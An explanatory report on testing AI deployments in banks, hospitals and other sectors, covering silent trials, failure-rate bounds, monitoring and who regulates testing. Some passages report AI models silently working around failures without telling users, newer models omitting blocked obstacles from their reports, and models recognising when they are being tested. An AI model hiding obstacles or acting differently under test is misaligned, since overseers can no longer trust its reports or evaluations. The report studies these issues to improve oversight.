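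## Which tests find deployment failures, and how much testing do they need?

A few dozen test questions can expose a system that makes mistakes as often as New York's chatbot did. They can't show that serious mistakes are rare, and they miss faults that appear only with live data or real users, which take other kinds of test to find. Deployers usually start with tests that can't harm anyone and involve real customers last. Suppose the bank from the earlier examples puts its assistant through all of these tests.

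### Describing the setting

The bank must first decide what counts as a failure. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) recommends consulting the people who will use a system, are accountable for it or are affected by its results, then turning their concerns into things an evaluator can observe. Its example is a publicly owned railway that wants software to rank applicants for safety-critical jobs. The railway's staff might ask whether the tool saves time or creates rework. Evaluators would also consider how the ranking could change recruiters' behaviour. For example, recruiters under pressure might read only the top-ranked applications, which a test of the ranking model alone wouldn't reveal.

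At the bank, a call centre employee mentions that many people who ask about fixed-term accounts are relatives of a customer who has died. The project team had planned only for account holders, so the assistant has no way to check a relative's authority. Without that conversation, nobody would have put such a case in the later tests.

This stage requires some interviews and workshops. Language models can help by summarising policies and past records, but Holmes and colleagues say that evaluators usually learn about time pressure and informal workarounds only by talking to staff. The method finds only problems that people can foresee. The railway example illustrates the method but doesn't measure how many failures it would prevent.

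### Local validation on past cases

Next the bank gives the assistant 2,000 old enquiries and compares its answers with the correct ones. The assistant quotes the wrong charge for every account that came from a smaller lender the bank once took over. The search program doesn't find that lender's documents because they use another name for the charge, a difference nobody had remembered in the interviews.

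Local validation takes fairly little work because the cases already exist, although staff must establish the right answers and the bank needs permission to use customers' data. It can find faults in the documents, the instructions and the model. It can't show how customers would respond to an answer, and it may miss faults in live connections if the old enquiries come with the account details already attached.

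### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the bank corrects the search program and the assistant then answers 2,000 fresh cases without a mistake. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

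For 2,000 cases, the upper limit on the rate of wrong answers is 0.15%. If the assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day, the bank can't rule out 15 wrong answers a day.

| Independent cases without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the bank would need about 47,000 cases to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. If the people checking the answers notice only half of all failures, the limit on the true failure rate is twice as high.

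The evidence the bank needs depends on the task. It might accept one wrong answer in 100 about opening hours but want far fewer mistakes when the assistant blocks cards. Bajaj proposes setting such "failure budgets" by type of use, with the strictest for systems that make critical decisions.

The formula also assumes that each case adds new information. Asking 30 questions in 1,000 different wordings each produces 30,000 answers, but these are much weaker evidence than answers to 30,000 different questions. The earlier test of ChatGPT Health had this weakness, since its 64 emergency responses came from only four cases.

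Testing at one hospital can show that a system works with that hospital's records, equipment and staff, but another hospital may have a fault that affects every patient. The same calculation applies to hospitals as to cases. If testers choose one hospital at random and find no such fault, the 95% upper limit on the share of hospitals with the fault is 95%, however many patients they test there. If they find no fault at ten randomly chosen hospitals, the limit falls to 26%, and with 30 it falls to about 10%.

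### Running silently beside existing practice

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the system handles live cases but nobody acts on its output. The bank's assistant drafts answers to real enquiries while staff reply as usual. On busy mornings the account look-up takes too long, and the assistant falls back on a general fee table without mentioning it. This failure did not appear in the earlier test because the old enquiries included the account details, so the assistant never used the live look-up.

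*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger fault that a children's hospital in Toronto found this way. The hospital's model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. On a random fifth of the original cases, its AUROC was 0.90, where 0.5 is no better than chance. From August to December 2020, researchers ran it on new patients without showing doctors the predictions. The AUROC fell to 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney as needing surgery.

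The researchers first suspected that differences between the patients explained the model's poor performance, because the new patients were younger than those in the original data and had more obstructed kidneys on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. They then checked the image files and found that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model raised the AUROC to about 0.85.

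This was mainly an integration failure, and the original test couldn't have found it because all of its images were in the old format. The researchers had used the new patients to find the fix, so they needed other patients to confirm it. They added the first group to the training data, retrained the model, and ran a second silent trial, in which it reached at least 0.91.

A small silent trial can find a severe fault with far fewer than 30,000 cases, although it can't show that rare faults are absent. In the original test, the model correctly cleared 69% of kidneys that didn't need surgery. At that rate, the chance of it flagging ten such kidneys in a row, from ten different infants, would be about 1 in 120,000, so a run like that would be strong evidence that something was wrong.

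Silent trials don't reveal whether people would misunderstand the output or trust it too much, because nobody sees it. Their value also depends on how well the output is checked for correctness. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer described checking the output against what was true of the patients at the site. There are no formal guidelines for these trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Melissa McCradden, one of the university's researchers who led the review, wants silent trials to become mandatory before medical organisations adopt AI tools.

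The main drawback of a silent trial can be the time it takes. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that listed 100 people at risk of homelessness within 12 months. The researchers had to wait a year to see how many would use homelessness services. Twenty-two did, close to the 20% they had expected, although with only 100 people the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 31%. The list would have brought early help to 17 people whom the existing system missed, so the wait may have done harm. The silent trial couldn't show whether that help, rental assistance, would have worked, so the researchers planned a randomised trial to find out.

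### Trials with real users

The bank now invites 200 customers to try the assistant with practice accounts. The assistant correctly tells them that early withdrawal costs 90 days' interest. Many assume this penalty can only reduce the interest they have earned, and don't realise they could get back less than they paid in. The same answer had counted as correct in the silent trial. As in the Oxford trial of medical chatbots, testers have to ask people what they understood as well as check what the model told them.

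NIST, the US standards agency, has tried to include ordinary users in its evaluations through a programme called ARIA. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan a meal and plan a trip. These stood in for more serious tasks, with a spoiler, for example, representing private or dangerous information that an application should withhold.

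The pilot tested applications at three levels. Model testing used fixed prompts, in red teaming people tried to make the application break its rules, and in field testing people used it as they might in ordinary life. Red teamers and field testers answered questionnaires, and experts labelled the conversations from all three levels. NIST (2025) combined the results into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse, and published three examples. Each column below covers a different application and task, so scores can't be compared across columns.

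| Test level | Trip planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

A developer who used only the fixed prompts would have missed the television guide's worst result. Field testers rated the guide's answers poorly for helpfulness and completeness, though they didn't report spoilers.

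The meal planner did worst on the fixed prompts and best in the field test. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) suggests that users may have missed problems that experts noticed, that the application may handle single automated prompts badly, or that the prompts didn't resemble real use. NIST's materials offer some support for each explanation. There were only eight meal prompts, and some began with phrases such as "Actually, this is what I meant", which make little sense outside a conversation. Experts who labelled the field testers' conversations gave a risk score of 3.56, compared with 2.03 from the users, so user satisfaction is a poor substitute for checking the answers.

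These scores are weak evidence about the applications. Greenberg and colleagues warn that the meal planner's high scores came from small samples and that the method doesn't yet measure uncertainty. NIST had expected field testing to draw on a large number of human interactions, but the pilot had only 19 testers. A problem that affects 15% of users would have about a 5% chance of affecting none of them. The testers were also planning imaginary meals and trips, so they had little to lose from a bad answer.

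Trials like this cost more than automated tests because they need people to take part and experts to judge the results. In the pilot, seven annotators made 1,582 annotations across 508 conversations. When they first judged whether an application had broken its rules, they couldn't decide in 111 of 741 cases.

A deployer can't usually rely on its supplier to have run a trial. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that a study of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States found only three that had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

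### Staged release

The bank then opens the assistant to a random 5% of its customers. Many ask for a person as soon as they see a withdrawal charge, which participants with practice accounts had no reason to do because their money wasn't at stake. These customers join the same queue as people reporting stolen cards. This adds only a minute to the wait, but the bank can calculate that a full release would overwhelm its staff.

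A staged release limits how many people a fault can harm. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), which concerns software that assigns tasks to AI agents, recommends starting with low-risk tasks, setting hard limits on cost and delay, and keeping a way to pass work to a person. It also recommends setting success criteria before testing and reporting results separately for each kind of task, because an average can hide a harmful change in one of them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) calls for setting stopping rules in advance. For example, the bank might decide to withdraw the assistant if people reporting stolen cards wait more than two minutes. Without such a rule, managers who want the project to succeed could keep finding reasons to continue.

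Legara and colleagues, whose two education tools stalled in the Philippines, distinguish problems that should prevent even a limited release from those that should only limit the release to a pilot. An institution may have to stop if it isn't clear that it can legally share the data, but one that can train only a few operators could still run a small pilot with tighter safeguards.

The bank can also compare the 5% with other customers over the same weeks to learn whether the assistant is better than what it replaces. But a small release may include too few customers to reveal rare faults, and it can't reveal systemic failures. The bank also has to run two services at once, and any mistakes harm its customers.

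### Monitoring after release

Eight months after the full launch, the supplier updates the model. Its answers become shorter and leave out the warning that customers could lose part of their deposit. The bank had added this warning after the user trial. No earlier test could have found the omission, because the new version didn't exist.

The bank may not notice for some time, because customers who lose money may assume they misread the terms and not complain. Bajaj classed 53% of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning that people discovered them only weeks or months later through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The true share is probably higher, since the collection can't include failures that nobody discovered. A check could have caught many of the failures, but nobody had set one up.

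Monitoring can also count the wrong event. If the bank's dashboard records a conversation as resolved whenever the customer doesn't ask for a person, it counts customers who give up or believe a wrong answer as successes. Even an accurate measure can miss other changes. In one study that Bajaj cites, a system's accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five checks while the variety of its outputs fell to less than a sixth of its initial level.

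Records that a company keeps for a regulator can also mislead when people read them as measures of safety or quality. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines reports on self-driving cars. California required companies to report how often the automated system disengaged during road tests. A company could have a low rate because its cars are safer or because it tests them on easier roads. A national collection of crash reports can include the same crash several times and doesn't adjust for miles driven. Regulators can use both sources to spot problems, but not to rank companies by safety. Similarly, if the bank answered every complaint within the legal deadline, that would show that it handles complaints promptly, but not that the assistant gives correct answers.

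The bank can avoid many of these errors by having an employee check 300 randomly chosen conversations each month, whether or not anyone complained. If a month's sample contained no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 1%. Rare but severe failures could still be missing from the sample, so the bank also needs incident reports from staff and customers, with the records investigators need to trace a cause.

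Evidence on how well monitoring works is still thin, even in medicine. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) found 18 eligible studies of clinical AI after development, only some of which monitored systems in live use. Most of the live evidence came from wealthy countries, with an emphasis on radiology. Hospitals may do more monitoring than this suggests, because the review didn't systematically search internal reports. The review also found that monitoring was more useful when it came with a way to correct the problems it revealed.

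### When the model changes

If the bank had collected 30,000 clean cases before the update, they would be evidence about the old version. To see how much still applies, the bank could give both versions the same 3,000 cases. Even if their answers were equivalent every time, the versions could still differ in up to 1 case in 1,000. Adding this to the old limit of 1 in 10,000 gives a new limit of about 1 in 900, so the evidence is about 11 times weaker. The bank's own changes to instructions and documents can have the same effect.

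*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how developers can test a model update on recent conversations with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off at some point and have the new model write the next reply. This helps them find new kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how often known kinds will occur. Many frontier model evaluations have the problem that the model can pick up clues that it is being tested, and real conversations contain fewer of these clues. But the user in a recorded conversation can't react to the new reply, so the method would not show whether customers misunderstand it.

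An update may need another silent trial. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to embodied agents, which are AI systems that act through a physical or simulated body. Isolated tests found 60% of the faults that the researchers detected, and shadow running found the other 40%. Unstable behaviour when an agent retried a task appeared only under live timing, but isolated tests caught every case in which an agent became less able to recover from errors. The split depends on the faults in that experiment, so it may not apply to a bank.

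### Can small deployers afford this?

A small clinic may be unable to do this much testing. If 40 patients a day used its assistant, collecting 30,000 cases would take 750 working days, or about three years. Checking them at three minutes each would take 1,500 hours. The supplier would probably have replaced the model before the clinic finished.

But the clinic mainly needs to find faults in its own connections, documents and procedures, and doesn't have to prove on its own that the model rarely makes mistakes. Many of those faults affect a large share of cases. A fault that affects 1 case in 50 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 150 cases, which the clinic could collect in four days. A randomised trial would cost much more, and *AI as an intervention* recommends first learning as much as possible from silent trials.

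For rarer faults, clinics could pool their results. Thirty clinics of this size would collect 30,000 cases in 25 working days. They would have to use the same model version and agree on what counts as a failure. They should also report each clinic's results separately, because if the assistant failed in 3% of cases at one clinic and never at the others, the pooled failure rate would be only 0.1%. Sharing counts of cases and failures would require much less patient data than sharing the conversations. The supplier may be best placed to collect the counts, but it has an interest in the outcome. Lin and colleagues raise the same concern about self-driving car companies and recommend openness about methods and, where possible, independent replication.

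Shared test sites could reduce the cost further. The US medical research agency NIH and the non-profit research organisation MITRE recommend a common AI Assurance Lab for health research, partly because custom-built testing tools are inefficient. Such a lab could test a widely used assistant with several common record systems, leaving each clinic to check its own set-up. The hidden-data testbed run by NIST (2026) is less useful for this purpose because it doesn't cover the systems that deployers build around a model.

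NIST also offers guidance for organisations that want to design their own tests. It published a draft method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, in August 2026 and a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations in September. These can save a clinic from inventing a method, but someone still has to run the tests. A clinic with nobody to do that could limit the assistant to tasks such as drafting appointment reminders, where staff can easily spot a mistake before it reaches a patient.

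## Do more capable models remove these failures?

Testing every deployment is expensive, so a deployer might hope that the next generation of models will make much of it unnecessary. A better model could notice that the bank's fee table is dated last year, ask whether the account holder is still alive, or tell a lawyer that it has found no decision on the legal question. Many of today's deployment failures would then look like model faults that developers hadn't fixed yet.

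The argument that more capable models remove these failures has some merit, because as better models go on sale, more failures will disappear when investigators swap in another model to test for the cause. A better model can also help many deployers at once. For example, a model that reads dark photographs would help every clinic that uses it, while darkening an examination room helps only that clinic.

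Improved models seem to have reduced some of the earlier failures. Epic's redesigned sepsis model did better than the original at all four health systems that tested it. Charlotin attributes the recent fall in court cases with invented citations largely to better models and tools.

### What models do with the facts they receive

Tests without human users can show whether models have the abilities that the argument relies on, and the clearest success is in knowledge. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave five models 437 questions about skin conditions, based on case reports from after the models' training. Without help, GPT-5, the strongest model, answered 77.1% correctly, and Gemma 3, the weakest, answered 37.5%. A search program that supplied medical sources raised these scores to 80.5% and 60.2%. GPT-5 would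 therefore lose much less accuracy if the search program failed, although the comparison covered only questions for which the program had found enough evidence.

Models have improved less consistently at judging urgency. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* includes four pairs of older and newer models from the same families. Every message contained all the facts the model needed.

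| Older and newer model | Change in overall accuracy (percentage points) | Change in emergencies recognised (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.6 | −5.4 | +7.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro | +25.0 | −3.6 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 | −2.7 | 0.0 |
| Grok-3 and Grok-4 | +6.8 | +4.2 |

There were only 28 emergencies, so a change of 3.6 points is a single case. The pattern of errors is more informative. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* found that 97% of the chatbots' wrong answers were too urgent. The chatbots ranked the cases in a similar order and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between urgency levels. Those that missed fewer emergencies also tended to recommend unnecessarily urgent care more often. Where to draw those lines depends partly on how many unnecessary visits a health service can handle, which a more capable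 model can't work out from the patient's message.

A better model might ask the missing question, but that would help only if it used the answer. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with conversations between emergency nurses and patients, most of which were written by language models. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, had to choose one of five levels of urgency. Their scores measure agreement with the correct level, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. With a complete patient record, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. In a test on 50 conversations, each model could either choose a level or wait to read more. The best model scored 0.295, while three experienced clinicians who read the same conversations all scored above 0.88.

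The models could identify warning signs in the later parts of a conversation, but their choices depended almost entirely on the first four messages, in which the patient explained why they had come. Deleting a later part made almost no difference. The main tests ran with extended reasoning off, and turning it on made the four larger models perform worse.

Larger models scored higher than smaller ones from the same family, at 0.295 against 0.009 for Gemma and 0.195 against 0.016 for Qwen. This supports the case that more capable models would reduce these failures, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. But the best model tested still scored far below the clinicians.

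Questioning patients and judging how urgent their cases are also seem to be separate skills. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) tested the two separately with simulated emergency patients and found that models' performance on them didn't consistently match. A developer could therefore improve a model's questions without improving its decisions. Human staff also misjudged urgency in 32.2% of visits in a study of more than five million emergency visits cited in *ELICITED*, though they set it too low in only 3.3%.

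### Studies of people using newer models

The Oxford trial in which people did worse than the chatbots they consulted used models from 2024. Later studies show that people can benefit from AI advice but may also follow it when it is wrong.

Chanda and colleagues built a research assistant called CORA on Llama 4 Scout, a newer model from the same family as one in the Oxford trial. They gave 16 multiple-choice questions to each of 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each source it cited supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones, and only one physician did worse overall.

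This is a much better result than the Oxford participants had, but CORA's users were doctors, and each question already contained the facts they needed. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so part of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question a second time.

Trials with doctors have generally become more encouraging. In the trial described earlier, access to GPT-4 barely improved physicians' diagnoses. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials. In the first, from 2025, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In the second, from 2026, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's assessment before or after making their own. Neither trial showed that doctors with AI reliably did better than the AI alone. Reviews of such trials find an average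 benefit, but with a substantial risk of bias.

The largest of these studies with patients covered more than 10,000 visits to a Chinese public hospital in mid-2025. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their appointments. Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it, but among everyone offered it, the share of visits that ended with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%. The share that included a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from 23%. For patients who used the chatbot, the researchers estimate that the prescription share fell by 27 points and the testing share rose by 16.

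This may be because, in the conversations, the chatbot added a caution 87.6% of the time when it mentioned antibiotics but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. The effects were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' input. Chen and colleagues attribute the caution to developers' fear of legal liability, since a company risks more by recommending a drug than by recommending a test. That is plausible, and OpenAI's published guidelines list protecting the company from legal harm as an aim. But the experiment included only one chatbot, so it can't show why the chatbot was cautious.

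It is also unclear whether this was a failure. Doctors often overprescribe antibiotics, so fewer prescriptions may have been an improvement. Total spending didn't change, and patients were no more likely to return within two weeks. Patients with access did report being less satisfied and less inclined to follow their doctor's advice, but these survey estimates were imprecise. An evaluator who read the chatbot's replies one at a time would probably have approved of most of them. Researchers saw the shift only when they compared what happened to patients in the hospital. A more capable model that gave equally cautious replies could produce the same shift.

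To test directly whether better models remove these failures, researchers could give similar people the same tasks and randomly assign them older or newer models. The studies by Chanda and Chen each used a single system, so comparing them can't separate progress in models from differences in users and tasks. A randomized test is practical. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) gave three groups the same interface in Google's health app and varied only the instructions to the AI. Researchers could keep the instructions the same and vary the model instead.

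Most of this evidence is medical. In law, the number of court cases has fallen, which is encouraging, but that number reflects only the errors that courts found and doesn't measure how well people work with newer models. Evidence from doctors may not apply to someone choosing a pension, who has less training and may not learn for decades that the advice was wrong.

### Developers' tests are moving closer to the workplace

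Developers have started to test for some of these failures themselves. OpenAI's HealthBench gives a model a conversation about health and scores its next reply against criteria that doctors wrote for that conversation. Unlike a medical exam, it can reward a model for asking about something the user left out. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) used the benchmark to test a finished product, a medical assistant. But no patient reads the reply and acts on it, so a good score doesn't show that a patient would understand the advice.

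OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists HealthBench alongside other tests that resemble real use, including mental health conversations with simulated users, cases in which users had flagged errors, a broken search tool, and realistic work environments. The broken search tool is especially relevant to deployers because it tests the model's response to the user when a connection fails. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted prompt injection significantly better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

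OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

A deployer needs to know when a file is missing. The bank's assistant made a similar omission when it used a general fee table without mentioning that the account look-up had been too slow. A weaker model might stop or produce an obvious error, and someone would investigate. A more capable one may find a way to finish the task, and if it doesn't report the problem, staff have no reason to repair the connection. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. A company that builds its own system around the same model would have to write and test its own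 instructions.

OpenAI found that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores mean "we are losing ground", because models are getting better at recognising tests while their tasks are getting harder. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests. That makes good scores less reassuring, though it doesn't show that the model behaves worse in deployment.

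### Do people check a better model less?

If a model rarely makes mistakes, people may stop looking for them. Suppose the bank's assistant gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and staff catch 8 of them, so 2 reach customers. A new model gets 5 in 100 wrong. If staff check less carefully and catch only half of those, an average of 2.5 reach customers, slightly more than with the old model.

If *e* is the share of answers that are wrong and *c* is the share of wrong answers that staff catch, the share that gets through is:

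*e* × (1 − *c*)

If a new model improves enough, customers receive fewer wrong answers than before even if nobody checks its work. This happens once it gets fewer than 2 answers in 100 wrong. The danger is greatest when a model improves only a little but people trust it much more.

Experiments show that people accept wrong advice from machines. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2017 analysis of earlier studies, which found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the likelihood of an incorrect judgement by 26%. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even with visual explanations.

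The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably.

Automation bias may be smaller among professionals doing their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies but not in four others. Many of the nine used online workers who had little reason to care about the result. The four that did not find the bias all used experts on realistic tasks, and the evidence was much weaker in studies that did find it under those conditions.

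Chanda and colleagues' physicians didn't follow CORA blindly either. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. What they thought of its sources made a large difference:

| Situation | Physician saw no supporting source | Physician saw at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and CORA was right: adopted CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
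| Physician was right and CORA was wrong: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

Physicians had good reason to trust the sources: when most of those who rated a question saw support for CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But this trust misled them when a source only seemed to support a wrong answer. The size of this effect is uncertain because there were few such cases, and the questions with misleading sources may also have been harder. If better models make fewer obvious mistakes, a larger share of the remaining mistakes could be wrong answers that a source seems to support.

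None of these experiments varied the AI's reliability and measured whether people checked its work less when it was more reliable. They make that outcome plausible, but they can't show how much checking would decline or whether the decline would cancel out a better model's advantage.

### More authority and missing facts

A deployer may also respond to a better model by giving it more to do. Suppose the bank's old assistant handled 1,000 conversations a day and customers received wrong answers in 2% of them, or 20 a day. A new assistant that is wrong only 1% of the time without any checking would give 100 wrong answers a day if the bank let it handle 10,000 conversations. Employees would also have made mistakes in the other 9,000, so the total number of errors would rise by less than these figures suggest. But a wrong answer can also do more damage if the bank now lets the assistant move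 money. The Bank of England's survey of AI agents covers a single date, so it can't confirm the prediction that organisations will give better models more to do.

Missing information is harder for a better model to overcome. It can ask a patient about diabetes, but it can't read a blood test that the laboratory hasn't finished, or learn about an account that the bank's software doesn't show it. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* reports results for OpenEvidence, another medical AI tool, on the emergency cases from the ChatGPT Health study. OpenEvidence recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 25% of responses when it had only symptoms and history, and in none when it also had findings such as laboratory results. The percentages are rough with so few cases, but the same tool did better because it had more information.

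A good model can avoid some of these failures, because it can often recognise that something is missing and hand the case to a person. This works only if the deployment allows the model to ask or refuse, and if someone is available to take over.

### Which failures are better models likely to reduce?

The table sorts the failures by how better models will probably affect them if nothing else about the deployment changes. The confidence ratings are judgements based on the evidence above and on the earlier cases.

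| Failure | Probable effect of better models | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a court case or misreading a clear document | Large reduction | High |
| Missing information that the user could supply if asked | Some reduction | Moderate |
| Visible errors in the data, such as an old date or an impossible weight | Some reduction | Moderate to low |
| Facts that nobody supplies, slow connections, and notes sent to the wrong people | Little change | High |
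| Too much or too little caution for the local service | Little change | Moderate |
| People accepting a wrong answer | Fewer cases overall, but a smaller share caught | Low |
| Broken connections that the model works around without reporting | Possible increase | Low |
| Many firms failing or acting together | Possible increase | Low |

The first rating is high because a developer can measure these errors and train a model to avoid them. The second is lower because a model has to ask the right question and then use the answer, and the user has to understand the advice. The evidence for the third is mostly indirect, since few of these tests gave a model faulty data and checked whether it noticed.

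The evidence that hidden faults may increase comes from two of OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI has already found a partial remedy. The concern about firms acting together is that a clearly superior model would attract more of them and leave them sharing its faults. Competition between several good models would reduce that risk.

Deployers also have to install a better model before it can help anyone. Many hospitals were still using Epic's original sepsis model three years after the improved version came out.

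## Who tests AI in each sector today?

US hospitals could switch on Epic's original sepsis model without first testing it on their own patients, because no general rule required them to. Many of the other systems in the earlier cases didn't have to be tested either. Central evaluators test the most powerful models, mostly by agreement with the developers. Sector regulators tend to set what a hospital, bank, utility or lawyer must achieve and let each decide how to test its tools. Whether anyone must test a system depends on the country, the sector and often what the maker says it is for.

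### Central evaluators and their powers

The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, the second time in a month that it had declined to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

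An American office stopped some of the institute's work by asking two companies to wait, but the US government dropped the request within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again give the institute early access. British law played no part in either decision, and the institute could do nothing about the request.

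The British government still prefers voluntary testing. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the system but didn't rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing, a day after the head of the Secret Intelligence Service had urged developers to accept it. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports Reynolds's argument that a British law could make the country lose access to models developed overseas. That risk is real because Britain buys most of its advanced AI from abroad, but the autumn's events show that it can lose early access even without a law.

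Even with full access, the institute couldn't order a bank or hospital to act on what it found. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, praised the testing institute's technical ability but called it disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). A minister had told the House of Commons in May that other rules already cover AI "at the point of use", in a debate reproduced by Westminster Brief. The MP Anneliese Dodds objected that the institute's pre-release work hadn't stopped the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images.

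The institute's US counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is smaller and has no more power over developers. It receives $10 million a year, while the UK institute gets £80 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It also reported that CAISSI officials had begun reporting informally to a White House office, which critics fear could let politics influence the center's findings. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had earlier relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Hospitals can't use CAISSI's unpublished findings when choosing a supplier.

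In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). The White House finished the testing framework in August. It covers models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), so it has little to do with wrong answers in a clinic or a bank.

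The White House had not released the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unreleased in mid-October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was unclear which models the framework covered. Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The term fits in one respect, since Anthropic appears to have followed the White House's request about the UK institute without being legally required to.

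A new US task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has told developers they must report security incidents. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that one of the task force's leaders is building a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting. The example incidents all concern security, so an assistant that quotes the wrong withdrawal charge would probably not count as one.

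Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office has had the legal power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require changes and take a model off the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, it can run its own evaluation only to check compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole.

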